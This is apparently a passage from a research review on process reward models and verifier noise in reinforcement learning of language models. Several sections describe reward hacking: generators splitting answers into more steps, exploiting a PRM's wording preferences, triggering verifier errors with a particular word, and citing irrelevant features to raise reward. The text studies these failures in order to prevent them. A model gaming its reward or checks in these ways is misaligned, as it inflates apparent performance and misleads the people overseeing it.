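Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 wrong answers and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. These steps made up 34% of the solution on average. They also took AIME 2025 problems that a model had failed in all 32 attempts and had the model continue from the correct opening steps of those attempts. For 8 of the 30 problems in the set, at least one opening led to a right answer. The openings helped, but the comparison overstates how much, because the model got another 32 attempts from each one.

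They compared VPPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the common training method that compares each answer's reward with the group average, here using only the final-answer check. The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.2% | 16.8% | 37.1% |
| Final-answer check (GRPO) | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
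| Answer check mixed with average step score | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Partial reward for the share of sound steps, spread over the whole answer | 32.4% | 35.0% | 43.1% |
| VPPO | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

VPPO's gains over the answer check are modest, at 1.4 to 1.9 points. It also raised the share of AIME problems that the models solved within 128 attempts by 2.5 to 6.6 points. In contrast, mixing average step scores into the reward lowered accuracy for all three models. Spreading a partial reward over the whole answer mostly failed too, because it rewards the error and the sound steps before it equally.

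Even in this limited role, the reward could be exploited. In an early version, the generator learned to divide its work into more and smaller steps, which put more text ahead of the first flagged error. Liu and colleagues then withheld the reward from the end of the correct portion, over a stretch as long as the question. This greatly reduced the number of steps and improved accuracy.

### Letting the answer check decide when to use the PRM

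*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) restricts the use of the PRM further. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training uses only the answer check. If every answer is right, the model is not updated on that group. Training uses the PRM only when every answer is wrong, which leaves GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from. Such groups are common on hard problems. A generator with a 5% chance of solving a problem gets eight out of eight answers wrong 66% of the time. In the experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model got only wrong answers on 42% of the training problems from MATH and 79% of those from a harder set.

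Tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model separate the effect of this gate from the effect of rewarding individual steps. The figures are average accuracies over six benchmarks, and GRPO with the answer check alone reached 24.8%:

| How training used the PRM | Always | Only when every answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One reward per answer, the product of its step scores | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% |

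Both kinds of PRM reward did worse than no PRM when used without the gate, but better when used with it. The choice between one reward per answer and separate credit for each step also mattered much less with the gate.

Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter one. These figures are averages of relative improvements; the absolute gains over GRPO are 3.0 and 1.6 points. About two-thirds of the smaller model's gain comes from ten more correct answers on one benchmark. The larger model's largest relative gain, 50% on AIME, comes from solving one more problem out of 30.

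VeriGate credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step onward, the rule that Cheng and colleagues blame for collapse. It then subtracts the group's average sum and divides by the spread. This cancels any inflation that shifts or scales all the sums for a problem equally, but longer answers still have an advantage. If two wrong answers have three and six steps, all scored 0.8, the average sum is 2.4, and only the first three steps of the longer answer are above it. Training would favour those three steps although every step has the same score. The gate limits how often this can happen, which may be why the summing did no visible harm.

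Scoring the answers with a second PRM, not used in training, revealed the hacking. On hard problems, the generator trained on the product of step scores from Qwen's PRM averaged 0.51 with that PRM and 0.03 with Math-Shepherd's. VeriGate's generator averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both generators were right less than 2% of the time, so the first one's high score came from fitting Qwen's PRM, not from better mathematics. VeriGate's higher score with Math-Shepherd's PRM didn't mean more correct answers either.

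### How random errors scale the learning signal

Some reward errors merely slow training down. Suppose, as before, that a verifier accepts a share $\alpha$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\beta$ of right ones, independently of everything else about the answer. If the generator is right with probability $p$, the average reward is $p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha$. Subtracting it leaves

$$\text{right answers: } +(1-p)\,J, \qquad \text{wrong answers: } -p\,J, \qquad J=(1-\beta)-\alpha .$$

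A perfect verifier has $J=1$, so noise multiplies the learning signal by the true-accept rate minus the false-accept rate.

If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, $J$ is $0.9-0.2=0.7$. When half the answers are right, the average reward is 0.55. After subtracting this average, right answers get +0.35 on average and wrong ones −0.35, compared with ±0.5 under a perfect verifier. If the verifier instead accepts 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, $J$ is −0.1. The average reward is still 0.55, but right answers get −0.05 and wrong ones +0.05, so training makes the generator worse.

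*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a theory of GRPO. The theory predicts that wrong answers disappear during training if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. Between 0 and 1, $J$ affects how fast the generator improves but not where it ends up, so training takes roughly twice as long with $J=0.5$ as with $J=1$. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which changes the speed of training but not its direction.

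They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs, with unit tests as the reward and random errors added to the results. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After two passes through the data, the averages over five runs were:

| True-accept rate | False-accept rate | $J$ | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
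| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The sign of $J$ predicted the direction of learning, and at $J=0.7$ the model kept 73% of the gain from clean rewards. The runs were too short to show whether training on noisy rewards eventually catches up with training on clean ones. False accepts did more harm than false rejects at the same $J$ of 0.3, so $J$ alone doesn't determine the effect of noise. Dividing by the spread of the rewards may be part of the reason. When only 13% of answers are right, a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer gives few rewards, so the spread is small and dividing by it strengthens the signal.

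### How much random noise training tolerated

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also trained models, mostly Qwen3 8B, to write programs. In their main experiment, they randomly chose some groups of answers and inverted all the test results in those groups. Up to a noise rate of 20%, the final score stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% reached without noise. The loss was 1.4 points at 25% noise and 2.0 at 30%, and performance dropped substantially at noise rates of 40% and above. The margins of error are wide; at 20% noise, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

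Inverting whole groups is an unusually mild kind of noise because it either leaves a group's ranking intact or reverses it completely. At a rate of 20%, four groups in five still have the correct ranking. Errors in individual answers scramble the ranking within a group. At a rate of 10%, inverting whole groups lowered the best score from 90.0% to 89.1%, while inverting individual answers lowered it to 86.4% and inverting individual test results lowered it to 85.4%. The last two figures come from two runs each, but they are a better guide to the effects of a PRM's errors than the 20% figure because a PRM misjudges individual steps and solutions.

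Results from other models are another reason not to assume a general tolerance level. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment that inverted the rewards for a share of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions affected, compared with 75.9% without noise, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is still 0.4. In another study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, and the gain mostly failed to appear in other model families. PURE's best results used the same model, so its benchmark gains are weaker evidence about the PRM than its collapses are.

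### From whole answers to steps

Both noise studies mainly concern verdicts on whole answers, but the formula also applies to steps. A PRM gives a score instead of a verdict, so the difference between the average scores of right and wrong steps replaces $J$. If a cut-off turns the scores into verdicts, $J$ applies directly. In the PRMBench results given earlier, $J$ is 0.26 for Qwen's PRM and 0.40 for PRISM.

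Combining step judgments into one judgment of the whole solution can weaken the signal. If a PRM accepts 95% of correct steps and its errors are independent, it accepts every step in only 60% of correct ten-step solutions. If it also accepts 20% of wrong steps, it accepts every step in 13% of ten-step solutions with a single wrong step. $J$ therefore falls from 0.75 for single steps to 0.47 for these whole solutions.

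$J$ can also be negative for a real PRM. On hard GPQA questions, the lenient PRM in the previous section accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so $J$ was about −0.02. Training on those verdicts would either fail to improve the generator or slowly make it worse.

Plesner and colleagues drew new, independent noise each time a problem came up, so an error that favoured a bad answer once would usually not favour it again. A PRM gives the same text essentially the same score every time, so its errors recur. They can still behave like random noise if they depend on details the generator cannot reproduce. But if they depend on a recognisable feature, training repeatedly rewards that feature.

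### Errors the generator can learn to trigger

A low error rate before training gives little protection against such errors, because the rate depends on what the generator writes. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of most wrong ones, but it always accepts wrong answers with a certain feature. At first only 1% of wrong answers have it:

| Share of wrong answers with the feature | False-accept rate | $J$ |
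|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.35 |
| 100% | 100% | −0.10 |

This verifier initially looks better than the one with $J=0.7$, but training favours the feature from the beginning because wrong answers with it earn an average reward of 1.0, while right answers earn 0.9. As the feature spreads, $J$ falls below zero even though the verifier has not changed. When errors are random, no kind of wrong answer earns more than any other, so the generator has nothing to learn from the errors.

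The generator will learn to exploit the feature only if the feature brings a high enough reward. If the verifier automatically accepted wrong answers with the feature only half the time and otherwise treated them like any other wrong answer, their average reward would be 0.55. That is more than other wrong answers get and might help the feature spread while right answers are rare, but right answers would still get more. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues that fit this account. On arithmetic tasks, a verifier error that rewarded answers containing a particular word reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Another error of this kind held accuracy at 64.3%, and one that operated only half the time had no such effect, because the generator didn't learn to exploit it. The damage depended on how much reward the feature brought and how often the generator produced it at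 the start.

Systematic errors do less harm when the generator can't exploit them. In one study in the review, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points by accepting wrong programs, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed. PRMs appear to have errors that a generator can exploit. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a generator on a PRM's scores, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared once they rephrased the generator's answers. Much of what it had learned was therefore wording that the PRM scored higher.

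Most such studies have to infer hacking from final results, because the true quality of each reasoning step is unknown. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) uses a task where a program can compute that quality. A model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and the exact reward measures how well the features the model cites match those that determined the decision. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on deliberately degraded versions of this reward and recorded the exact reward during training.

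| Training reward | Final training reward on new rules | Exact reward on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | – | 0.731 |
| Exact | same as exact reward | 0.871 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Whether the model cited the features that mattered, ignoring extras | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Whether the decision is right | 1.000 | 0.714 |

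The second and third rewards listed after "None" in the table are too generous because they don't penalize the model for citing irrelevant features. The model learned to cite more and more of them, which raised its training reward while its explanations got worse. Checking only the decision failed because the model almost always got the decision right, so 137 of the 150 training steps gave it nothing to learn from.

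Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each reward preferred the worse of two explanations. The generous reward, which ignores extra features, did so 13% of the time, and the exact reward with 15% random noise did so 14% of the time. Yet the noise only weakened learning, while the generous reward gave the model something to exploit. In the original runs, generous rewards did 2.3 times as much damage as overly strict ones for the same rate of wrong preferences. Repeat runs with other models and settings confirmed that the generous reward does harm, but the amount varied. The task is also very different from mathematics, and these rewards are fixed rules, whereas a PRM is a learned model whose weaknesses are harder to list in advance.

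Mixing in true rewards helps, but the amount needed depends on the error. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, as Gupta and Joshi report them, using a trusted verifier at every tenth training step turned a lasting plateau into a delay. Preventing collapse required a trusted verifier at every second step, and even then the generator kept producing the feature that triggered the error. PURE stayed stable when ground-truth answers were available for only a tenth of its problems, but the failure it had to prevent was replies with no mathematics in them, which any answer check catches.
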